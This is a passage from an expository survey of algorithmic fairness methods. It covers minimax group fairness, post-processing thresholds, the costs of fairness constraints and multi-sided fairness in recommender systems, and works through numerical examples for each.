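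Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, turned minimax training into a game with a convergence guarantee. As in the subgroup method of Kearns and colleagues, two algorithms play against each other:

1. A *regulator* gives each group a weight, starting with its share of the population.
2. A *learner* trains the model with the lowest weighted sum of group losses.
3. The regulator multiplies each group's weight by an amount that grows exponentially with the group's loss under that model.
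4. After many rounds, the system makes decisions with a model drawn at random from all the rounds.

With K groups, the largest expected group loss is within ε of its lowest possible value after ln K / (2ε²) rounds. For four groups and ε = 0.01, that is about 6,900 rounds, with a model trained in each. The guarantee requires the random draw. In the example with three models, the learner never picks model 2, but drawing model 1 or 3 with equal probability gives each group an expected loss of 5, lower than model 2's 6.

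The guarantee also requires the learner to find the best model in every round. It can do so for linear regression, but no efficient method is known for minimising the number of classification errors. For classification, Diana and colleagues therefore use a smoother loss and describe their algorithm as a principled heuristic.

They compared it with an existing method that forces error rates to be equal, using the same kind of classifier on the COMPAS data and groups defined by race and sex. Under minimax, the largest group error was about 0.325 and the smallest about 0.295. Under the equal-error method, every group had an error of 0.38 to 0.39, so equality made all of them worse off. (These are errors on the training data.)

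That comparison probably overstates how much equality raises error. Diana and colleagues point out that one can equalise errors by taking a minimax model and adding mistakes for the better-served groups. Here, that would give every group an error of about 0.325. Any error above that comes from the method or from the restriction to one type of model, rather than from equality itself. Equalising would still raise the better-served groups' errors without lowering any other group's.

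Minimax is of little use for false positives alone, because a model that predicts that nobody will reoffend has none. A second version of the game therefore minimises overall error while keeping each group's false positive rate within a chosen limit. When Diana and colleagues minimised overall error on COMPAS without a limit, the highest false positive rate in any group was about 0.37. With a limit of 0.05, the overall error was 0.39, and with a limit of zero it was 0.44.

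*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) extends the learner–regulator game to systems that make sequences of decisions.

### Choosing weights to suit a fairness measure

Minimax may not suit an organisation that cares about a particular fairness measure, such as equal opportunity. A common approach is to add a penalty for unfairness to the average loss. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) show that, on three samples of US employment data, this approach produced models that were off the Pareto frontier of men's and women's losses, so another model could have served one sex better without harming the other.

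Their alternative is a **bilevel** method, in which one optimisation problem contains another. The inner problem trains a model on a weighted sum of the group losses, which keeps it on the frontier. The outer problem adjusts the weights to minimise the chosen measure of unfairness. To do this, the algorithm estimates how a small change in the weights would alter the trained model and, in turn, the measure. One version updates the model and the weights together, which avoids retraining from scratch after every adjustment. If the chosen measure is the largest group loss, the method reduces to minimax.

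In tests on 102 census datasets, with men and women as the groups, the method's average individual unfairness on new data was 0.295, compared with 0.337 for minimax and 0.343 for equal group weights. Accuracy was about 76.3% for all three. In 40 regression runs, the method reduced a different unfairness measure from 1.07 under minimax to 0.87, while prediction error rose slightly from 2.53 to 2.56. The gain seems real but moderate, and it came from searching for the right weights rather than from sacrificing accuracy.

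The theory behind the bilevel method assumes strongly convex losses, and the experiments used only linear models. Even for these models, unfairness often had several local minima as the weights varied, so the search may stop at suboptimal weights. The method also rules out levelling down by design, because it only returns models on the frontier. An organisation that accepts the previous section's arguments for levelling down may want a model off the frontier.

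Minimax solutions are not always Pareto-optimal when losses are convex, although Tanji and colleagues state that they are. Suppose one group's loss is 1 whatever the model does. A model that gives the other group a loss of 1 and a model that gives it a loss of 0 are then both minimax solutions, although the second dominates the first. Strict convexity would rule this out, as does Martinez and colleagues' explicit requirement that solutions be Pareto-optimal.

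### Thresholds set after training

**Post-processing** leaves the trained model alone and changes how its scores become decisions. In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro described a method that uses a different rule for each group. For equal opportunity, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the true positive rate at every possible threshold in each group, using people whose outcomes are known.
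2. List the combinations of thresholds that make these rates equal.
3. Choose the combination with the lowest overall cost of errors.

The applicants in the section on individual fairness have repayment chances spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in A and between 0 and 0.8 in B. With a common threshold of 0.5, 78% of repayers in A get a loan, but only 61% of those in B. If the lender lowers B's threshold to about 0.37, 78% of B's repayers also get a loan. The share of defaulters who get a loan rises from 22% to 37% in B, close to A's 39%. Exact separation would require equal rates for defaulters too, and the method may have to choose between thresholds at random to equalize both rates.

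This approach takes little computation and works with a model that the lender bought and cannot retrain. It can equalise the chosen rates almost exactly if there is enough data on each group. But the lender must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. Diana and colleagues note that using protected attributes to make predictions is illegal in some areas, such as credit and insurance. Minimax training, by contrast, needs group membership only during training.

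Different thresholds also cannot make the scores more informative. Martinez and colleagues added Hardt's adjustment to their minimax model of intensive care to try to equalize accuracy across groups. The largest accuracy gap between groups fell from 17.1 to 11.4 percentage points, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.4%, and accuracy for the worst-served group fell slightly, from 72.6% to 72.0%. If a model predicts badly for a group, better data or retraining is more likely to help than changing the thresholds.

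### How to compare frontiers

Most of these methods have a setting, such as a weight, a limit or a threshold, that moves the result along a frontier, so reporting results for only one setting can be misleading. On COMPAS, the second version of the game by Diana and colleagues can have a highest false positive rate of 0.37 or 0.05, depending on the limit. Someone who compared 0.37 with a competitor's 0.2 would conclude that the competitor's method was fairer, even though the two might have identical frontiers. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework* for comparing the whole range of trade-offs that each system offers.

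The most common measure for this is **hypervolume**. With two losses, it is the area of all the points that are at least as bad as some available model on both losses and no worse than a chosen *reference point* on either. If the reference point is (12, 12), models 1 and 3 each cover an area of 12 × 2 = 24. These areas overlap by 4, so together they cover 44. Adding model 2 raises the total to 60. A weighted-sum method that finds only models 1 and 3 therefore scores lower than a Chebyshev method that finds all three.

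Hypervolume rewards both good results and variety, and it never scores a dominated set of options above the set that dominates it. But the choice of reference point is partly arbitrary and can change the ranking. With a reference point of (12, 12), models 1 and 3 together cover an area of 44, while model 2 alone covers 36. With (10, 10), models 1 and 3 cover no area, while model 2 covers 16.

Özbulak and colleagues add measures of how widely and evenly the options are spread and how many of them are non-dominated. They plot all the measures on a radar chart and use the enclosed area as an overall score. The chart is useful for seeing where systems differ, but the area is harder to justify as a score because reordering the axes changes it.

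Different measures can also favour different methods. Liu and Vicente compared their own method with the constraint method on 40 datasets. After they removed the constraint method's points that were dominated by its other points, the rest were slightly less likely to be dominated than their own method's points. Their method's points were better spread and had a larger hypervolume, and the method needed less computation. A lender that already knows roughly what compromise it wants should care most about the quality of the options near that compromise, whereas a wide spread is more useful to an organisation that has yet to negotiate one with its stakeholders.

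## How much does fairness cost the decision-maker?

The *price of fairness* is the relative loss in an objective, such as profit, when a decision-maker has to meet a fairness requirement. In the lending example of the first section, equalising approval rates by refusing 300 loans in group A cuts the lender's total from 1,400 to 800, a price of 43%. The price was much lower in Liu and Vicente's test on the Adult census data. A measured price can be misleading, because the records may be wrong or the original system may have been poor.

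### Why there is usually a cost

If a lender already uses the most profitable rule possible, a fairness requirement cannot raise its profit. At best, the rule already meets the requirement and profit stays the same.

Small departures from the optimum usually reduce the decision-maker's gains only slightly, though. Suppose again that repayment chances are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 in group A and between 0 and 0.8 in group B, with 1,000 applicants in each. If the lender gains 10 on a repaid loan and loses 10 on a default, it breaks even on an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying.

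| Thresholds in A and B | Approval rates in A and B | Expected profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 4,250 | – |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 56.25% and 43.75% | 4,187.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 50% and 50% | 4,000 | 5.9% |

Halving the gap costs only a quarter as much as closing it, because the applicants nearest to the break-even point bring in almost nothing. For the lender in the first section, however, each refusal cost the same amount, because all the applicants it approved in A had the same 80% chance of repaying.

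How much accuracy the decision-maker loses also depends on the fairness criterion. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would satisfy separation without losing any accuracy, since it would make no errors in either group. Independence would still reduce its accuracy. With base rates of 50% and 20% and 1,000 applicants in each group, any common approval rate between those two figures requires 300 wrong decisions, so accuracy falls from 100% to 85%. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) cites a result by Menon and Williamson that a system can maximize both accuracy and fairness only if the outcome is unrelated to group membership. The example shows why this holds for independence, but perfect prediction is an exception for separation.

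Dai and Xiao conclude that independence tends to reduce accuracy, while error-rate criteria and calibration often reduce it little or not at all. That is a reasonable expectation when predictions are about equally good for every group. When they are not, requiring equal error rates can also reduce accuracy substantially, as in the medical example based on Than's theorem.

### When the records are biased

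Researchers usually measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, which may contain the same bias as the training data. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants in group B would repay, but the records wrongly count 50 of them as defaulters because clerks treated their late payments more strictly. Measured against the records, a model that approves only the other 150 is 100% accurate, and one that approves all 200 is 95% accurate. Switching to the second model therefore seems to lower accuracy in group B by 5 percentage points, when it actually raises it by 5 and increases the true positive rate from 75% to 100%.

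According to *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Wick and colleagues found that fairness and accuracy rose together when they simulated fair labels for the test data. They concluded that the trade-off is a false notion if the test labels are as biased as the training labels. But a simulation has to assume how large the bias is, which a real lender rarely knows. The argument is a good reason to distrust a measured loss of accuracy, but it cannot show that fairness causes no loss at all.

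More data may not help, because a lender that collects more records from the same clerks would mostly collect more of the same errors. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers changed positive labels in the disadvantaged group to negative, varying the proportion from none to all. This had a large effect on the group's true positive rate, and it affected fairness much more than reducing the group's share of the data did.

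A fairness constraint can sometimes partly correct for biased training data. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) compares models trained on deliberately biased data with the best possible classifier. In exploratory runs, models adjusted after training agreed with that classifier about the minority group less often than models trained with the constraint did. On small, heavily biased datasets, the adjustment sometimes could not be applied.

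The choice of constraint also matters. If the lender in the example measures equal opportunity against its own records, the first model has a perfect true positive rate in B, because it approves everyone in B who is recorded as a repayer. The audit would miss the 50 people the model wrongly refuses.

### When current practice is poor

A decision-maker has to trade fairness against accuracy only when their system is on the Pareto frontier. If the system is well inside the frontier, they can improve both.

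Property tax in the United States seems to be such a case. Local assessors estimate what each home is worth, and owners pay tax in proportion. When assessors know little about individual homes, their estimates are too close to the average. Suppose they value a $100,000 home at $150,000 and a $300,000 home at $250,000. The owner of the cheaper home pays 50% too much and the other owner pays 17% too little. With better information, the assessments might be $110,000 and $290,000, which would be more accurate and fairer.

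Smith, Harvey and colleagues studied 26 million property sales in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026). Counties with more accurate property assessments also tended to have fairer ones. They then simulated assessment models for each county and tested them on the most recent year of sales. Adding information about the properties usually improved accuracy, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. They estimate that free Census data about neighbourhoods would significantly improve both in hundreds of counties.

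They also show when the two could conflict. If an old and a new model have the same average prediction, the gain in fairness from switching is proportional to

(variance of new predictions − variance of old predictions) + (old mean squared error − new mean squared error)

Fairness here means how closely assessments rise in proportion to sale prices. Better information about individual homes usually spreads the predictions out and reduces the error, so both terms are positive. But a model that reduced the error slightly by moving every estimate towards the average could make the tax less fair.

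Assessors had plenty of room to improve. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of their offices used automated valuation models, and the most common reason for not using them was a belief that existing methods worked at least as well. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a trade-off would appear once assessors had made the easy improvements. Their result also depends on defining fairness as proportionality, which perfectly accurate assessments satisfy. Perfectly accurate lending decisions, however, can still violate independence.

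### Thresholds on the most accurate model

A poor starting point can also distort comparisons between fairness methods. If a new method comes with a better underlying model, its fairness may seem to reduce accuracy less than it does. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) identifies this as one of two common errors in earlier comparisons with group-specific thresholds, the post-processing method described in the previous section. The other is to compare thresholds that satisfy equalized odds exactly with methods that satisfy it only approximately.

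Their remedy for the first error is *unprocessing*, which means taking a model trained to be fair and choosing new thresholds for each group that maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how accurate the model's scores would be without the constraint. For example, suppose an ordinary model is 80% accurate with a 20-point gap in error rates, and a fairness-trained model is 78% accurate with a 5-point gap. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the second model's accuracy only to 79%, the first model has the better scores, and adjusting its thresholds to reduce its gap to 5 points should leave it at least as accurate as the second model was with that gap.

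They tested this idea on six tabular datasets, five from the American Community Survey and one on medical expenditure, with between 49,000 and 2.3 million rows. They compared 20 methods: four standard types of model without any fairness constraint, and 16 pairings of a model with a fairness method. With some datasets used twice, for different sets of racial groups, there were 11 tests and 11,000 models. Each test worked as follows:

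1. They trained 1,000 models, 50 for each method, with different settings.
2. They unprocessed every model and picked the one with the highest accuracy.
3. For that single model, they computed the most accurate group thresholds at each permitted gap in true and false positive rates, in steps of 0.01.
4. They compared the results with all 1,000 original models on separate test data.

In every test, the most accurate model with thresholds applied matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

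A theorem from the 2016 paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro helps explain this. If a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions in squared error, adjusting its thresholds is close to the best way to equalise error rates. Cruz and Hardt think modern methods probably come this close on tabular data. Researchers have constructed counterexamples for other measures of error, but none seem to have arisen in these datasets.

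On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing had come from a fairness method. Some fairness methods also beat ordinary training on test accuracy, possibly because they used more computing time. One of them took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary version. An organisation that adopts such a method may see its accuracy rise, but this doesn't show that the fairness constraint leaves accuracy unharmed. The gain comes from better scores, which the organisation could also use without the constraint.

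The experiment shows which method gives the best trade-off, but it does not show that the trade-off is small. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 between some of the four racial groups, and closing a gap that large may greatly reduce accuracy even with the best thresholds. The comparison also covers only equalized odds and assumes that the decision-maker can use group membership in its decisions, which is not always legal.

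### Tests on other data

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a standard threshold tool in eight evaluations based on seven data sources, including farm loans and school grades. The tool reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where groups' rates of positive predictions initially differed by more than 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where they initially differed by less than 5 points.

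These results are less discouraging than they look, because Narla set the thresholds on the same data that had trained the models, whereas Cruz and Hardt used separate data. Models tend to perform better on their training data than on new data, so thresholds chosen there may not suit new people. All five failures among the high-disparity cases disappeared when Narla either used separate data for the thresholds or excluded very small groups. The near-fair cases are too few to support a firm rule, but a small measured gap may be mostly chance, and thresholds that correct a chance gap can create a real one. Narla did not compare thresholds with other fairness methods, so the study tests the tool but does not replicate Cruz and Hardt.

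Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where models may be further from the best possible predictions. Other methods have had some success on such data, including Mondal and colleagues' method on celebrity photographs. *FairNet* (2025) presents a method that detects likely bias and then corrects the network's predictions. According to its title, this causes no loss of performance, and its experiments cover celebrity photographs and two text datasets, including one on hate speech. These experiments suggest that fairness can be achieved with little loss of performance on images and text too, but they do not establish that setting thresholds on the most accurate model would achieve it with the smallest loss.

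Sometimes the scores matter more than any threshold, for example when doctors see the highest-risk patients first. *FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adjusts only the highest scores in the disadvantaged group and leaves the other group's scores unchanged. On public and clinical data, this often made the ranking fairer across groups with a slight loss of overall ranking accuracy, and occasionally a gain.

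### Profit and welfare instead of accuracy

The value of a percentage point of accuracy depends on which errors it removes. For the lender in the first section, ten extra defaults cost 300, while refusing ten people who would have repaid costs only 100 in lost profit. Gupta and colleagues therefore compute the frontier between the decision-maker's average utility and the goal of the social planner from the first section, and the parties choose a point on it. An egalitarian planner wants the smallest gap between the groups' average utilities, and a max-min planner wants the highest utility for the worst-off group.

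The paper's main example uses the German Credit dataset, with men and women as the groups. A borrower gains 10 from a loan she repays, loses 5 if she defaults, and loses 1 if the lender refuses her a loan she would have repaid. When each group could have its own rule, the lender could meet the max-min planner's goal and keep about 98% of its maximum utility. Eliminating the gap between men and women left the lender with less than 75%.

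The difference probably arises because the lender and its borrowers mostly want the same thing. In this example, a default costs the lender only 1% of the loan. On a two-year loan at 5% simple interest, it earns 10% if the borrower repays, so it expects to profit from anyone with more than about a 9% chance of repaying. Borrowers benefit from approval if their chance is above 5/16, or about 31%. The lender can help the worst-off group by refusing applicants between those two figures, who bring in little profit. To equalise the groups, it may also have to make the better-off group worse off by refusing good customers.

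The 98% and 75% figures should not be taken as estimates for real lenders, few of whom lose only 1% of a loan when a borrower defaults. The dataset is also weak. Cruz and Hardt avoided it because it has only 1,000 applications, dates from 1973–75 and does not reliably record applicants' sex. The model that Gupta and colleagues trained on it was 98% accurate on the training data but only 72% on the test data. The example does show that two reasonable ideas of fairness can cost the decision-maker very different amounts in the same setting. When the researchers measured utilities, they also found that rules optimal for accuracy and equal opportunity covered only a small and often inferior part of the range.

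### Randomised decisions

Gupta and colleagues also ask whether a lender can do better by leaving some decisions partly to chance. Instead of approving everyone above a threshold, it approves an applicant with score h with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(h − γ)))

Here γ is the score at which the chance is 50%, and β determines how steeply the chance rises around that score. With γ = 0.5 and β = 10, applicants with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 have chances of 27%, 73% and 98%. A very large β gives an ordinary threshold.

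Randomising between rules can help because gaps that favour different groups can cancel out on average. Suppose one rule earns the lender 100 and leaves group A's utility 2 higher than group B's, while another earns 90 and leaves group B's utility 2 higher. Choosing between them with a coin toss earns the lender 95 on average and gives both groups the same expected utility.

The researchers tested thresholds and randomised rules on two synthetic datasets and three real ones: German Credit, 98,859 applications to the lender Home Credit, and 4,559 intensive care patients with sepsis. The table shows test-set results for the egalitarian planner. Each score is a hypervolume, which measures a whole frontier (see the previous section), scaled so that 1 is the best possible.

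| Dataset | One rule for all: thresholds | One rule for all: randomised | Rule for each group: thresholds | Rule for each group: randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic credit | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic hiring | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| German Credit | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Home Credit | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Sepsis | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

On every dataset, allowing a separate rule for each group helped more than randomising. Where the decision-maker has to use one rule for everybody, randomising recovered part of the difference on three of the five datasets. The large gain from separate rules on German Credit was measured on a small test set, so it may be partly luck. For the max-min planner, randomising changed the scores by at most 0.02.

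These gains depend heavily on the decision-maker's utilities. When Gupta and colleagues varied them in the synthetic credit data, randomisation brought no improvement if the lender's gain from a repaid loan was no larger than its loss from a default. Most lenders are probably in that position, since interest on a loan is usually much smaller than the loan itself. The results may be more relevant to hiring, if an employer gains far more from a good appointment than it loses from a bad one.

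### When the best rule refuses the best candidates

Wilms and Heitz seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that every Pareto-optimal rule uses a fixed threshold for each group, with no randomisation. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker knows each person's chance of the outcome and can choose a separate rule for each group. It also assumes that fairness is measured by a single score based on the groups' average utilities, which can be egalitarian, max-min or one of several other kinds.

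The thresholds may be *upper bounds*, so that the decision-maker approves people below a certain chance of success and refuses those above it. A version of one of their examples shows how. A hospital gains 1 when it treats a patient who is ill and loses 0.5 when it treats one who is not. The treatment is worth 1 to patients who are ill and, because of severe side effects, −1 to the others. Suppose one group has 100 patients with about a 90% chance of being ill and 100 with about a 60% chance. Treating all of them gives the group a total benefit of about 100. Now suppose a second group is worse off, and the hospital has to reduce the first group's total to 60 to make the two groups equal.

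| Rule for this group | Treated at 90% | Treated at 60% | Patients' total | Hospital's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the most likely to be ill | 75 | 0 | 60 | 63.75 |
| Treat everyone with a 60% probability | 60 | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| Treat the least likely to be ill first | 50 | 100 | 60 | 82.5 |

The proof works by exchange, which the lottery in the second row illustrates. Treating 10 fewer patients from the 90% group lowers the patients' total by 8 and the hospital's by 8.5. Treating 40 more from the 60% group raises the patients' total by 8 and the hospital's by 16. The patients' total, and so the fairness score, is unchanged, but the hospital gains 7.5. Wilms and Heitz show that such an exchange is always possible unless the rule is already a threshold, so no other kind of rule is Pareto-optimal.

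The hospital refuses the patients who are most likely to be ill because refusing one of them reduces the group's total by 0.8, compared with 0.2 for a patient from the 60% group. It therefore needs far fewer refusals to reach the target. This is an especially harmful form of levelling down. A max-min planner would not want it, and with these utilities the planner's best rules would all be ordinary lower thresholds.

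In Wilms and Heitz's own version, two groups have different distributions of risk, and the upper bound is optimal over most of the frontier. As the permitted gap shrinks, the hospital first treats more and more people in the better-off group who are unlikely to be ill, until it treats everyone. If the gap has to fall below about 0.18, the hospital starts refusing those most likely to be ill.

Upper bounds can be optimal in such cases only if approval is good for some people and bad for others, depending on their chance of the outcome. If approval is worth the same to everyone, which is an implicit assumption of independence, the best rules are always minimum thresholds.

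The theorem applies however the decision-maker builds its system, provided the system uses the same information. Wilms and Heitz found that their thresholds gave a better frontier on the Adult data than Liu and Vicente's training method. Liu and Vicente's models had no access to people's sex, yet the fairer ones still behaved roughly as if they used different thresholds for men and women, presumably because other data revealed people's sex. Removing group membership from the data therefore does not guarantee that a system treats people with equal risks alike.

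The frontier's position depends only on the utilities, the fairness score and how the chances are distributed in each group, so an auditor can estimate it without building a full prediction model. The auditor can then check whether a fairer rule was available at the same profit, which matters in some discrimination cases.

### Thresholds or lotteries?

The two results are compatible because they apply to different sets of decision rules. Wilms and Heitz allow any rule for each group, including upper bounds on the score. Gupta and colleagues consider only rules under which a higher score never lowers the chance of approval, and some of their tests use one rule for all groups.

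When the same decision rule applies to both groups, the theorem does not apply, because the decision-maker cannot change what happens to one group without affecting the other. Randomisation may then be the only way to reach some compromises. Randomisation helped most in this setting on both synthetic datasets and on Home Credit.

With separate rules, the hospital example suggests an explanation. If the hospital may not favour patients who are less likely to be ill, its best rule is the lottery, which earns 75 compared with 63.75 for the lower threshold. The upper bound earns more than either, but Gupta and colleagues exclude it. In their German Credit example, borrowers' break-even chance is 5/16, which means an upper bound could be optimal, so randomised rules may partly substitute for upper bounds. This is an inference, since they did not test upper bounds on that data. Their setting also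 differs from the theorem's because the lender's profit varies with the size and length of each loan, and the scores are only estimates.

The theorem also does not cover two-part requirements such as equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt explain that meeting equalized odds exactly can require random decisions for all groups but one. In one of their examples, allowing a difference of 5 percentage points removed the need for random decisions. An organisation that wants to avoid random decisions may therefore prefer to allow a small difference.

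A lottery can give different decisions to two identical applicants, and Gupta and colleagues accept that a decision-maker would have to explain and audit it. They suggest using a lottery only when the outcome is very uncertain. An upper bound treats identical applicants the same but turns away those with the strongest claim. In the example, the hospital would gain 7.5 by using an upper bound instead of the lottery, but it would be hard to defend refusing treatment to the patients most likely to need it for that gain.

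## What does fairness to one side of a marketplace cost the other?

A lender that adopts a fairness requirement usually bears the loss itself, whereas a marketplace can pass the loss on to its users. If a music service recommends a little-known artist to a listener, another artist loses that place and the listener may hear a song she likes less, while the service may lose nothing.

### What each side wants

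Researchers usually start from *relevance scores*, which predict how much each consumer would like each item. Suppose a music service recommends two artists to each of four listeners, with these scores:

| | Artist A | Artist B | Artist C | Artist D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Listener 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Listener 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Listener 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

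A consumer's utility is usually the total relevance of the items on her list. A provider's utility is usually its *exposure*, the number of lists on which it appears, sometimes with extra weight for the top positions. The platform may care about revenue or about keeping consumers and providers from leaving. Shafiloo, Stratigi and Stefanidis, in *A Survey on Multisided Fairness in Recommender Systems*, also count individual items as stakeholders, because a provider can get plenty of exposure even when the platform keeps showing the same few of its items.

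If every listener gets her two best artists, each listener's utility is 1.8 and the total is 7.2. But A appears on four lists, B on two, and C and D on one each. Exposure can be even more concentrated on real platforms. In *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms*, Biswas, Patro and colleagues (2022) built ordinary 20-item lists from Google reviews of New York businesses and from Last.fm listening records. The less-exposed half of the providers got between 5% and 32% of all exposure, depending on the data and the scoring method.

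### How to share exposure

A platform can guarantee every provider a **minimum exposure**. The music service has eight places for four artists, so it can guarantee them at most two places each. Its best option is then to recommend A and B to listeners 1 and 2, and C and D to listeners 3 and 4. The listeners' total utility falls from 7.2 to 6.0, or 17%, and listeners 3 and 4 bear the whole loss. Biswas and colleagues compare such a guarantee to a minimum wage, which sets a floor without requiring equal incomes. The highest possible guarantee, though, makes exposure equal or nearly equal.

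Another approach is **exposure in proportion to merit**. Merit can mean total relevance or, as *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) notes, the size of a provider's catalogue. A's scores add up to 3.4 out of 8.8, so A should get about 3.1 of the eight places. If the service uses lotteries to meet fractional targets, the listeners' total is about 6.65, between the other two results. Biswas and colleagues object that relevance scores are only estimates. If the scores already favour popular providers, proportional exposure preserves the inequality.

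*Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) proves that merit-based exposure can even hurt both sides. Suppose two listeners get one artist each. The first values A at 1 and B at 0, and the second values B at 1 and A at 0.8. Giving both their favourite also gives the artists equal exposure. But A's total relevance is 1.8 and B's is only 1, so merit-based exposure entitles A to 64% of the places. The service would then have to show A to the second listener 29% of the time. That listener's utility would fall from 1 to 0.94, exposure would become less equal, and neither listener would gain. In the construction used for the paper's proof, the consumers' loss approaches a sixth of their total utility.

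**Envy-freeness** requires that nobody would prefer someone else's recommendations. This holds automatically when all consumers get their best lists, so it matters mainly when a platform departs from those lists and could concentrate the loss on a few people. On dating sites, people may also envy each other's positions in the lists shown to potential partners. *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026) gives an example in which one person sees two candidates, and the second position gets half as much attention as the first. If the candidates' chances of a match are 1 and 0.9, putting the better match first gives an expected total of 1.45 matches, but the other candidate envies the top position. Choosing the order by coin toss removes the envy and lowers the expected total only to 1.425.

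**Lorenz dominance** compares distributions of utility on one side of the market by their running totals, added from the lowest utility to the highest. One distribution dominates another if its running total is never lower and is higher at some point. Under the definition given by Do and colleagues, a policy is fair if no alternative dominates it on one side without lowering any running total on the other.

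In the music example, the lists that guarantee two places to every artist fail this test. The listeners' utilities are 1.2, 1.2, 1.8 and 1.8, so the running totals are 1.2, 2.4, 4.2 and 6.0. If the service instead draws lots among listeners 2, 3 and 4 for A's second place, each of them expects a utility of 1.4, and the running totals become 1.4, 2.8, 4.2 and 6.0. The lottery is better because it raises the first two totals without lowering the others or changing the artists' exposure.

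Do and colleagues find undominated policies by maximising a welfare function that favours the worse-off on each side. Someone still has to choose how much weight to give each side and how much priority to give the worse-off. In a test on mutual follows between 13,000 Twitter users, one setting of that priority more than doubled the total utility of the worst-off tenth but cut the total across all users by more than 60%.

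### Taking turns: FairRec

FairRec, the algorithm that Biswas and colleagues propose, combines minimum exposure for providers with a relaxed form of envy-freeness for consumers. With m consumers, k places on each list and n items, it works as follows:

1. The platform chooses a share α of the highest possible minimum exposure. The algorithm creates α × mk/n copies of each item, rounded down.
2. The consumers take turns in a fixed order. Each takes the item she values most among those that still have copies and are not yet on her list. This continues until the copies run out or a consumer has nothing new to take.
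3. If some lists still have empty places, the turns continue from the next consumer, now with unlimited copies.

For the music service, α = 1 gives two copies of each artist. In the first round, everyone takes her favourite. In the second, listener 1 takes B and listener 2 takes the last copy of A. Listener 3 would have liked A but has to take D, and listener 4 takes C. With α = 0.5 there is only one copy of each artist, so the copies run out after one round and everyone then gets her second choice as usual.

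The resulting lists are *envy-free up to one item*, meaning that any envy disappears if we remove the best item from the envied list. Someone earlier in the order never envies someone later, because she chooses first in every round. Someone later chooses before the earlier person's next turn, so she likes her own first choice at least as much as the other's second, her own second at least as much as the other's third, and so on. Any envy she feels must therefore come from the earlier person's first choice.

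Every provider appears at least once if the lists together have at least as many places as there are providers. With α = 1, at least n − k providers reach the full guarantee, where n is the number of providers and k is the length of each list. For 855 businesses and lists of 20, that is at least 835.

In tests of the full guarantee with lists of up to 20 items, consumers kept nearly all the utility of their best lists. Providers lost on average up to 20% of the exposure they would have had on ordinary lists. However, the Last.fm test was undemanding because it had 17,632 artists and only 1,892 listeners. The highest possible guarantee was therefore zero appearances for lists shorter than ten and two for lists of 20.

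Do and colleagues compared their welfare approach with an earlier version of this method on Last.fm data. When exposure inequality was moderate or low, the welfare approach gave listeners more total utility. This is plausible because taking turns does not maximise total utility.

### Putting fairness to a vote

FairRec applies one definition of fairness to all providers. Aird, Štefancová and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice for Heterogeneous Fairness in Recommendation*, let several definitions operate together. Their system, SCRUF-D, represents each fairness concern by a software agent. For a micro-lending site, one agent might promote loans from neglected countries and another loans above $5,000. Each time a user arrives:

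1. The system calculates how fairly it has recently treated each agent's group, and how well the group suits this user's tastes.
2. An allocation rule selects the agents that will take part. It can choose the one whose group is furthest from its target, or draw one by lottery with better odds for groups that are badly treated and suit the user.
3. The ordinary recommender and the selected agents each rank the items, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

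One of the voting rules is the Borda count, which gives each artist points for its position in a ranking, here 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the recommender ranks the artists for listener 3 as C, A, D, B, and an agent that promotes D ranks them D, C, A, B. If the recommender has a weight of 0.6 and the agent 0.4, C gets 2.6 points, D gets 1.8 and A gets 1.6, so D takes second place from A.

The Borda count uses only the order, so it ignores that listener 3 values A four times as much as D. Another rule, rescoring, adds a bonus to the relevance scores of promoted items. A bonus of 0.5 would raise D to 0.7, and A, at 0.8, would keep its place.

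Rescoring gave the best results in tests on micro-loans and films. With micro-loans, it scored above 0.9 out of 1 on a combined measure of the three agents' fairness, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell most when the system picked the worst-treated group without considering the user's tastes.

Those results depend on targets that the researchers set, such as drawing 20% of recommended loans from neglected sectors. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that domain experts choose SCRUF-D's agents, and suggests that agents could represent groups of stakeholders instead. The agents also need designing and calibrating for each new dataset, which is why *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) left SCRUF-D out of its comparisons.

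### Why differences in taste help

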